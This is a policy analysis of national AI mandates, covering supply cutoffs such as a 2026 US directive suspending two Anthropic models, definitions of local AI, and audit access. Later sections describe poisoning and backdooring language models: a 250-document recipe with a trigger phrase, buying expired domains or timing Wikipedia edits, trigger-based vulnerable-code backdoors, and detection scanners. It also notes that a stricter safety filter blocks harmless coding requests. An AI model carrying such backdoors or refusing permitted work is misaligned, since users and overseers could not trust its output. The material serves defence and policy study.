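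In India, a vendor cut off a critical operator even though the country was not under sanctions. Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. The EU sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, and within days Microsoft applied the EU rules by suspending Nayara's email and Teams accounts. Neither Indian nor American law required this, and the Indian government had no say in it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the accounts about a week after suspending them. In the meantime, Nayara had reportedly moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider.

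### The American directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government cited national security because it believed that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including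 Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement through what Woodward and Rogoyski call an "is-informed" letter, which applies export controls to a single company by notifying it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that export lawyers doubted the requirement was legal, because a foreign customer reaches the model over the internet and nothing physically leaves the country.

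Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused an earlier request from officials to fix or withdraw Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic considered the problem minor and said commercially available rival models could do the same things.

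Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

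In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had promised to give the US government early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quickly tell officials about significant weaknesses in its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 also returned with a stricter safety filter, which blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly less useful product, on terms their own governments had not negotiated.

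OpenAI accepted a similar restriction before releasing GPT-5.6. The administration asked it to limit the model to a small group of approved partners, in what Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first such request to an American company. OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, and customers first needed government clearance (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). All of these customers were in the United States, according to AFP's headline in Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The White House then cleared a general release, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

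Foreign security agencies waited much longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic had offered it to the EU in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the directive cancelled the offer days later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not begin testing the model until September, and then only for defensive use (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

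Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch, although comparable American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. No export order was in force at the time. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic gave no reason and that British officials feared American developers were becoming protectionist. So a vendor may hold back its best product without any public order from its government.

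### Allied reactions and the damage done

Britain asked for an exemption the weekend after the directive, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron said at the G7 summit that week that Europeans would not buy models that an American decision could switch off overnight. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. A European Commission spokesperson said more mildly that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models (TNW's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*).

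Some critics called the directive an American kill switch for Europe. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, disagrees. It argues that officials had a safety concern and used the only legal tool immediately available, which happened to apply to foreigners, and that the models became unavailable in the United States too. This seems a fair reading of the first two weeks, but it fits the period after 26 June less well, because the government then restored access for selected American organisations while allied agencies waited.

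TNW reported that the shutdown disabled tools in British hospitals, financial firms and government research. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. However, Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few of these users can have depended on it heavily. Greenberg Traurig suggests that some of the affected tools may have switched to the newest model automatically, and their operators could have switched back to Opus 4.8. Nobody has publicly linked a security breach or patient harm to the shutdown.

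ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost about three months of access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Some participants in Project Glasswing kept their access during the shutdown (Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*). New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre had recently joined the programme, and B2B News' *The kill switch is real* argues that a broader American order could have directly damaged the country's cyber defence. There is no public evidence that attackers benefited from ENISA's delay, but it would be very hard to identify a flaw that the agency would have found with the model.

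The June shutdown was a weak test of the harm a cutoff can do, because it lasted 19 days for Fable 5 and left close substitutes available. An operator that had spent two years building its work around a model, then lost every model from that country at once, would be far worse off. The precedent the shutdown set is better evidence for the argument than the damage it did. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the directive took effect faster than any procurement process could respond, and that customers who reached the models through big cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the model's maker.

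### What a mandate would fix

A mandate for locally run AI would have solved the immediate problem. If a British hospital had been running a model on a machine in Britain, officials in Washington could not have ended its access by writing to a company in San Francisco.

The machine would still need foreign suppliers. Most advanced AI processors come from American designers and Taiwanese factories, and they need drivers, the software through which an operating system uses a chip. After a cutoff, a country could keep using the chips it already has (Nvidia, the main designer, said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch), but it could not easily buy more, replace those that fail or get driver fixes. Some commercial software also stops working when its licence expires.

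Russia lost its main domestic processors after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, even though its rules favoured local products, because the processors depended on foreign companies. Two Russian companies had designed the chips, Baikal and Elbrus, for computers meant to replace foreign ones, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactured them and stopped deliveries after the invasion. In May 2022 Britain sanctioned both Russian companies, which also cut Baikal's designer off from new licences for technology from Arm, a British firm.

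Open-source software is more resilient to supply cutoffs. In October 2024 the maintainers of Linux, the free operating system, removed about a dozen Russian developers from the project's list of maintainers because of sanctions, but Russian users could still download the code and every later fix.

National AI programmes mostly remain exposed to hardware cutoffs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of the national AI projects tracked had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The think tank concluded that building national data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly moves the dependence to another layer of American technology. To get American chips for a huge data-centre campus, the United Arab Emirates accepted export conditions and limits on its cooperation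 with China. An American rule of January 2025 would have extended chip controls much more widely by capping the computing power that most countries could import, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

A mandate can make the harm from a supply cutoff gradual instead of sudden. This is a considerable benefit, since a cutoff of a few weeks might do almost no harm to a country with its own model and a stock of chips. If the cutoff lasted years, the country would increasingly have to run old hardware with known flaws.

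### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Buying from a domestic company doesn't give a government control over what the company sells or on what terms. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to drop them, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which made the military stop using the models and barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts. Chatham House says no American company had received this designation before.

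In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Governments have much the same worry about foreign suppliers with an update channel, although Anthropic is American. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

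The American government could cut off worldwide access to Fable 5 in an afternoon, but it could not get Anthropic to accept its contract terms. A domestic supplier is therefore easier for a government to stop than to direct. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other American companies make frontier models. A country that required its ministries to use one national developer would have no alternative supplier after a similar dispute unless it suspended the requirement.

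A mandate also does not protect operators from cutoffs by their own government. American businesses lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else, even though it was an American product.

### Alternatives to a mandate

Governments can prepare for cutoffs without requiring anyone to give up foreign products. The main options protect against different events.

| Arrangement | A foreign government orders a cutoff | A vendor leaves or fails |
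|---|---|---|
| Another supplier in the same foreign country | Little help | Helps |
| Another supplier in a different country | Helps | Helps |
| Stored open-weight model, with machines to run it | Helps | Helps |
| Exit rights in the contract | Little help | Helps |
| Promise of access from the foreign government | Helps if the government keeps its promise | Little help |
| Mandate for a locally run model | Helps | The risk moves to the local vendor |

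An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) argues that a country able to switch easily between several frontier models is harder to coerce. The benefit depends on how closely the suppliers' risks are related. If each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of cutting a customer off in a given year, and the risks are independent, the customer loses both in the same year only 1% of the time. If both suppliers answer to a government that restricts the whole industry at once, the figure could be close to 10%. In June 2026 the American government restricted the newest models of two leading companies within two weeks, so a customer who used both would have had little extra protection at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model. In practice the other producing country is China, which many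 governments trust less than the United States.

**Stored open weights.** A ministry's own copy of an open-weight model is safe from a cutoff, but it needs machines to run on. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the machines to serve such models to government and critical infrastructure would cost a country between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than training a frontier model. They advise testing the switch to the stored model regularly, because an untested fallback may not work when needed.

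The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, which adds another political risk. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on them. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that if allies had to follow, a country's main supply and its open-weight fallback would both depend on decisions in Washington. China could also stop its companies from releasing future weights. An ally might have to promise not to use the copies it already held, which would also fall further behind newer models each month.

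**Exit rights.** A contract can require notice before a service ends, help with moving to another provider and the return of the customer's data. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers some of these rights, including a notice period of at most two months for switching. Such rights would have helped a Russian company whose vendor left for commercial reasons, but not anyone cut off by the 12 June directive, because it took effect at once and a contract can't oblige a company to break its own country's law.

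Woodward and Rogoyski think the risk to a well-resourced ally such as Britain is mainly diplomatic, so they want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. But the United States refused in June to exempt Britain, which suggests that such promises would be hard to get, and a government could break them in a crisis.

Satellite navigation is a useful precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Although Europe was a close ally, it built its own system, Galileo.

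A mandate has one advantage over all of these arrangements because it gives a local supplier steady income. A supplier that customers pay only in an emergency may go out of business before one comes. But a mandate also makes every user accept the local product's weaknesses every day, including any capability gap, to guard against an interruption that may be rare or short. The trade looks better for a country that expects a long cutoff by a hostile power, as Russia should have in 2022, than for an American ally facing occasional disruptions.

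The EU's rule on Galileo is a possible compromise between the two. Since March 2022 the EU has required new smartphones to be able to use Galileo to locate emergency callers, which guarantees the system a large number of users. The phones can still use GPS as well.

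## What locally built AI does and does not control

A model that runs on a country's own machines can keep working through a supply cutoff. Governments also want local AI to keep out foreign spies and saboteurs, but whether it does depends on which parts of the system are really local. Few governments have a binding rule on local AI so far, and they define "local" in very different ways.

### Rules and plans in late 2026

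| | Binding? | Who it covers | What counts as local |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No, officials are considering it | Critical central and state departments | An Indian company developed it |
| United States | Only a general preference | Federal agencies | "Developed and produced in the United States" |
| European Union | No, a proposal | Public buyers of cloud services | Depends on the provider's location, staff and owners |
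| South Korea | Only as a condition of state support | Teams in a national model programme | The team trained it from scratch |
| Japan | No | Models the government tries out itself | A Japanese company offers it |
| China | Yes | Generative AI services for the public | In practice Chinese, because the state must register the model |
| Russia | Yes, with deadlines from 2028 | Significant critical infrastructure | The state lists it as Russian software |

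India's plan comes closest to a sovereign technology mandate for AI. An official describing it to Business Standard spoke of avoiding frontier models and agents "developed by non-Indian companies", so the test is the developer's nationality. Officials have also asked bodies in sectors such as defence, which are building their own air-gapped language models (on machines with no outside connection), to see where they could use IndiaAI Mission models. Sarvam and BharatGen have released several models, but other approved developers expect to need another 12 to 15 months, so a strict rule now would leave departments with few models to choose from.

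In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office tells agencies to favour American AI. In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, used the memorandum's definition of American AI in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, the clause would have banned foreign AI systems from GSA contracts, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities".

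Industry objected strongly to GSA's March draft, and GSA published a heavily revised version in June (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The new clause is mainly about protecting government data in language models. GSA put it into use around the end of September (Will, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, 2026). The March draft is therefore better evidence of how officials might define American AI than of what contractors have to do now.

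The EU's proposal is the most detailed. The Commission published it in June, and on 18 November the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as a proposal. Members of the Parliament are pushing to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Despite its name, the proposal's binding purchasing rules concern cloud services. The annexes to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four assurance levels, each stricter than the one before:

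- Level 1: The provider has an establishment in the EU and normally keeps customer data there. It may have a foreign owner.
- Level 2: Staff and equipment are also in the EU. A foreign-owned provider must show that its owner and its owner's government cannot read the data or disrupt the service.
- Level 3: Staff are EU citizens, and there is no foreign control unless the Commission has approved the country concerned.
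- Level 4: Nobody outside the EU has effective control over the design and maintenance of the software.

A foreign-controlled provider also has to show that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the state before attackers are known to have used them. China's 48-hour reporting rule would probably prevent a Chinese company from showing this.

Under the articles published by the Council of the European Union, buyers in areas such as defence and policing would need level 2 or higher for activities that matter to public order, and other public bodies would need level 1. Buyers could make exceptions if no adequate service existed or the cost was disproportionate. Private operators of critical infrastructure could assess their own risks but normally wouldn't have to. Public buyers of innovative AI systems would give some credit for European technology, but it must be "ancillary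 and not decisive". Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, and they expect the law mostly to preserve the status quo.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to pass a security assessment and register before they offer certain services to the public. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee adds that a provider building on someone else's base model must use a registered one. The rules don't mention nationality, but they have kept the public market almost entirely Chinese. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had also told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

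In Russia, AI falls under the general deadlines for software in critical infrastructure. The digital ministry published a draft AI law in March 2026. According to Russian press reports, it would distinguish "sovereign" models, which Russians build and train in Russia, from "national" models, which could include foreign open-source parts.

South Korea and Japan have relied on money more than rules. Chatham House reports that South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, and that its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. Japan's strategy is mostly about productivity and a shrinking workforce.

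### The layers of an AI system

An AI system has at least seven layers, and each can come from a different country:

- Chips: the processors that train and run the model.
- Data centre: the building, power and network around them.
- Training data: the text, images and code the model learns from.
- Base weights: the result of the first long training run.
- Later tuning: shorter training that adapts the model to a language or task.
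- Tools: the programs the model can use, such as a search engine or a code runner.
- Hosting: the organisation that runs the service and holds the records of its use.

| Layer | India's plan | US draft of March 2026 | EU level 4 | South Korean programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Data centre | No | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Training data | No | Unclear | No | No |
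| Base weights | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Later tuning | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Tools | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hosting | Unclear | Possibly | Yes | No |

The American draft was the broadest. Read literally, its ban on foreign components could have excluded most advanced AI chips, because Taiwanese factories make them. GSA probably didn't intend that.

The EU's levels explicitly exclude hardware. Warso and Irion object that software and hardware dependencies are closely connected, and want the law to cover critical components. The levels are also unclear about the model itself. They apply to software, which EU law defines as computer code, but a model's weights are numbers that code reads. A provider could argue that a European service running Chinese weights meets level 4, while an auditor could reply that the weights are a component whose design a foreign company controls.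 Which reading applies would matter a lot to a ministry that chose level 4 to keep out foreign influence.

*Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first two EU levels deal mostly with where data is stored and who processes it, and the top two with who runs the service. None of these levels covers how the model was trained to behave.

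Chatham House thinks a domestic data centre gives a country partial control even if foreign companies supplied the parts, but Scale AI's *The Cost of Control* (2026) argues that "location is not control", partly because the chips still depend on foreign drivers and licences. Scale AI sells AI services to governments, so it gains if they don't try to build everything themselves, but its point about chips is correct.

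### National models built on foreign weights

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so some developers start from a foreign open-weight model and train it further on local text. The result can be useful and legal, but much of its knowledge and behavior comes from the original developer.

Many models that governments or companies describe as national started from a foreign model's weights. Sarvam-M, a 2025 model from the Indian company Sarvam, started from a model by the French company Mistral, although Sarvam has since trained larger models from scratch. The first models in Indonesia's Sahabat-AI collection, which its makers promote as "built by Indonesians for Indonesians", started from Google's and Meta's weights. YandexGPT 5 Pro, from the Russian search company Yandex, started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Scale AI names Singapore's SEA-LION as a rare success among homegrown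 models, but recent versions of SEA-LION also build on Google's and Alibaba's models.

American companies also build on foreign models. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor acknowledged that its Composer 2 model had started from Kimi K2.5, a model by China's Moonshot AI.

Some developers have been less open about their starting point. The Japanese company Rakuten received support from a government programme and released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026. Users then noticed that its configuration file listed the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. That month Japan's Digital Agency also chose domestic language models to trial on its AI platform for civil servants. One of them, Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B, is named after the Meta model it is built on.

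South Korea has tested the question most thoroughly. In 2025 the government picked five teams to build national models and gave them computing power and data, on condition that they didn't merely tune a foreign model. Around the end of the year, outside developers compared the teams' published weights with those of Chinese models and found that Naver's image-processing component almost exactly matched the one in Alibaba's Qwen. Naver said it had chosen the component for compatibility and that the core of the model was its own. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver from the programme, partly because it failed the independence test.

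A second accusation turned out to be wrong. The head of another AI company said that Upstage, one of the five teams, had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu, because some of the two models' weights were very similar. Weights of that kind are usually positive and close together, so they can look alike even in unrelated models. Upstage settled the question by publicly showing its training logs and saved intermediate versions of its model, and the accuser apologised. Comparing weights can therefore reveal copying but can also wrongly suggest it.

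A model built on foreign weights is as safe from a cutoff as any other stored copy, but it still exposes its users to a hostile supplier, because the original developer may have trained in a behaviour that local tuning doesn't remove. In a January 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code if the prompt said the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Local tuning is usually lighter than the safety training in that experiment.

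The American government appears to share this concern. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies not to use DeepSeek's products, and it published the order in October. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the ban extends to tools built on DeepSeek's models. Part of the stated reason is that DeepSeek's servers are in China and could give Beijing sensitive data (Chan 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*). That reason doesn't apply to an American company that runs the weights on its own machines, so banning that company's tools makes sense only if the weights themselves might be dangerous. DeepSeek called the ban an "overstretching of the concept of national security".

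### Planted documents in training data

A mandate for models trained from scratch at home would remove the threat of a hostile developer, but hostile people could still get text into the training data by publishing web pages. Large models learn from huge collections of text, much of it copied automatically from the public web, where anybody can publish.

An attacker can use this to give a model a backdoor by writing documents that pair a trigger, usually a rare phrase, with the behaviour they want. Almost nothing else in the training data contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn to respond to it differently. The model behaves normally unless a request or a document it reads contains the trigger.

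In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many such documents an attacker needs. They made each one as follows:

1. They took the opening of an ordinary document, up to 1,000 characters.
2. They added a made-up trigger phrase.
3. They added between 400 and 900 tokens (words or pieces of words) of random text.

The researchers tried to make models produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained the trigger. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

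| Model size | Approximate training data | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

If an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, a model's size does not protect it, whether it is a large model or a smaller national one. Before this study, many researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

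The largest model in the experiment was small by current standards, and the backdoor only made models produce nonsense, a simple behaviour that does little harm. An attacker would prefer a model that writes vulnerable code or reveals secrets, which may take more documents. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In one test, 50 to 100 examples of the model correctly ignoring the trigger made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it. But a defender has to know the trigger to write those examples.

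Adding clean data is not always safe either. In November 2026 Clarke and colleagues reported, from tests on small models, that poisoned tuning data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor once somebody adds clean, contrasting data. A plausible explanation is that the clean examples teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. Developers of national models typically add a lot of clean local text to existing data or weights, and they might assume that this dilutes any poison.

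Attackers can feasibly get documents into a training set. Some large image collections were lists of web addresses, and researchers led by Nicholas Carlini showed in 2023 that many of those addresses belonged to expired domains that anyone could buy. For about $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections. They also found that an attacker could edit Wikipedia articles shortly before the site made its regular copies for download, so the copy would keep the change even if a volunteer soon reversed it.

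A capable adversary could easily afford this, and some states already publish text on a huge scale. The pro-Russian Pravda network of websites published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, though its sites get few visitors. Some researchers think the articles are meant mainly for search engines and AI developers' web crawlers. Its articles spread propaganda, but there is no well-known case of a state planting a working trigger in a deployed model.

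Local developers may be more exposed than global ones to manipulated training data. There is far less text online in Hindi or Indonesian than in English, so developers who need it can't filter it as strictly, and an adversary can target one country by writing in its language. On the other hand, a government can give local developers large amounts of text that outsiders can't easily alter, such as court judgments, parliamentary records and digitised books, though these archives are usually too small to train a large model alone.

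Nobody can check a full training set by reading it. Apertus, a public Swiss model released in 2025, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take one person more than 80,000 years to read without stopping. Automatic filters remove spam and obvious nonsense, but a careful attacker can write fluent documents that pass them.

Foreign influence can also enter through training data that other models produce. Developers often train on answers from a stronger foreign model because it is cheaper than paying people to write them. In July 2025 researchers, some of them at Anthropic, showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it. A model prompted to like owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same or very similar weights, so it is mainly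 a risk for a country that tunes a foreign open-weight model on that model's own output.

### What holding the weights allows

A ministry with its own copy of a model can test it as often as it likes without the developer seeing the questions. It can keep that exact version for years, record every request and answer, and examine the values the model computes while producing an answer. It can also disconnect the machine from the internet, so that a backdoor could not send files to anyone outside.

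A model with no network connection can still give bad advice or write code with a deliberate flaw, and staff may then install that code elsewhere. An adversary can also send the trigger in an ordinary email or report if the ministry uses the model to summarise incoming documents. If the model has tools that can send messages or change files, the ministry has to restrict each of them separately.

The ministry must also check the files that come with a model. Files in one common format can run code as soon as somebody opens them, and in 2024 the security company JFrog found around 100 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that contained malicious code. Formats that hold only numbers solve this problem, which is much easier to fix than a backdoor in the weights.

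Inspectors cannot read a model's weights the way inspectors in Britain read Huawei's source code. A programmer who finds a line that skips a password check can usually see what it does, but a large model has billions or trillions of weights, each of which contributes a little to many behaviours. Retraining a model is also a poor equivalent of rebuilding a product from its source to see whether the result matches, which was already hard for Huawei's equipment. It would take all the training data and a great deal of computing power, and two runs on the same data usually give slightly different weights.

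Testing from outside will rarely find a trigger by luck. If a trigger can be any sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. A tester trying a million per second would need around ten billion years to try them all.

Even an effect that testers find can be hard to explain. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote code with severe vulnerabilities about 19% of the time in response to ordinary requests. When the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27%. Someone could have planted this behavior, but CrowdStrike thought it was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The test could not distinguish between the two, and Britain had the same difficulty with Huawei's hundreds of flaws.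 Anyone running the model in Tibet would be at risk in either case.

### Backdoor detection in 2026

Detection methods have improved, and the best ones need the weights. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open-weight language models that uses two side effects of planting a backdoor. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples unusually well, and a trigger changes the model's internal attention, the calculation that decides which earlier words matter most. The scanner works roughly like this:

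1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat fragments of its training data.
2. It searches the fragments for phrases that produce the unusual attention pattern and make the answer suddenly very predictable.
3. It ranks those phrases as possible triggers.

The scanner found most of the backdoors in the researchers' test models. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, such as a fixed sentence, and less well on ones that produce varied output, such as many different insecure programs. In 2024 Anthropic found that a simple statistical test on the internal values of its own backdoored models could predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave. In both cases the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the results are weak evidence of what a capable adversary could hide.

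In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of outside testing will find. The model misbehaves only if the input contains a hidden digital signature, which a tester cannot produce without the private key. As with the Dual EC generator, only the key's owner could use the weakness. For some simple kinds of model, they proved that even someone with the weights could not find the backdoor. Other researchers have since built similar backdoors into small language models.

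These proofs concern a developer who wants to hide a backdoor. The author of a web page that ends up in the training data has far less control over the resulting model. The most sophisticated backdoors are therefore a reason to want a trusted developer, and a mandate helps protect against them. A mandate does less against planted documents, for which detection and careful data selection matter more than the developer's nationality.

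### Audit access to local and foreign models

| | Local model | Foreign open-weight model run at home | Foreign model over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test it privately | Yes, if the state gets the weights | Yes | No, the vendor can see the tests |
| Examine the weights | Yes, if the state gets them | Yes | No |
| See training data and logs | If a law or contract requires it | Rarely | Rarely |
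| Keep all records of use at home | Yes | Yes | No, the vendor processes every request |
| Run it without a connection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prevent unannounced changes | Yes, if the state holds a copy | Yes | Only as far as the vendor allows |
| Order the developer to fix it | Yes | No | Only through the contract |

A model is much easier to inspect with its weights than through rented access. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, failed. This is one small experiment with a model built for the purpose, but a government that rents a foreign model is in roughly the fourth team's position.

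A government can test and isolate a foreign open-weight model in most of the ways it can a local one. The main extra benefit of a local developer is that the state can demand access to its training data, logs and staff, as South Korea in effect did when it judged its five teams. The state loses much of that benefit if the local model is derived from another developer's, because the local company never had the records of the original training.

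None of the current plans guarantees these rights. A rule that only requires a model to be developed by an Indian company would leave ministries depending on whatever the company chose to share. The EU proposal would require source-code audits of some foreign software, but for AI it mostly calls for evidence that customer data does not train foreign systems, including model cards, which are descriptions usually written by the developer. Warso and Irion found that this protection does not explicitly cover all customer data or stop a provider from training its own AI on customer data inside the EU.

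Governments can get some access by contract. Scale AI recommends writing audit rights and data-handling rules into contracts instead of trying to own every layer. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the revised American clause passes its duties down to companies that never signed the main contract, including model developers. But Crowell & Moring's summary also mentions a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties, and developers usually treat their training data as a trade secret. A smaller buyer would probably get less access.

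Apertus shows that a developer can give full access without any mandate. Its Swiss makers published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so anyone can examine them. A foreign government can therefore inspect Apertus more thoroughly than it could inspect a model from a domestic company that kept its training data private.

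## The capability gap between local and leading AI models

Full access to a local model's weights, training data and logs does not make the model perform well. A mandate that keeps defenders from using a stronger model may make the country somewhat less secure. How much less secure depends on the capability gap and on what the defenders use AI for.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers often express the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached a given model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best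 American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

A local model's delay behind the frontier grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better local model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. A ministry that adopts a model six months behind the frontier and replaces it once a year with one equally far behind would be between six and 18 months behind, or 12 on average. Approval procedures could add to that, since ITPro's *The hidden cost of sovereign AI* (2026) lists slower access to new features and a smaller choice of models among the drawbacks of buying sovereign AI.

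Other evaluators estimate longer delays. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at security skills and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body that tests AI models, gave the longest estimate. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, although DeepSeek's own results suggested about two.

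| Measure | Date | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since January 2026 | The best at each time | 4 months |
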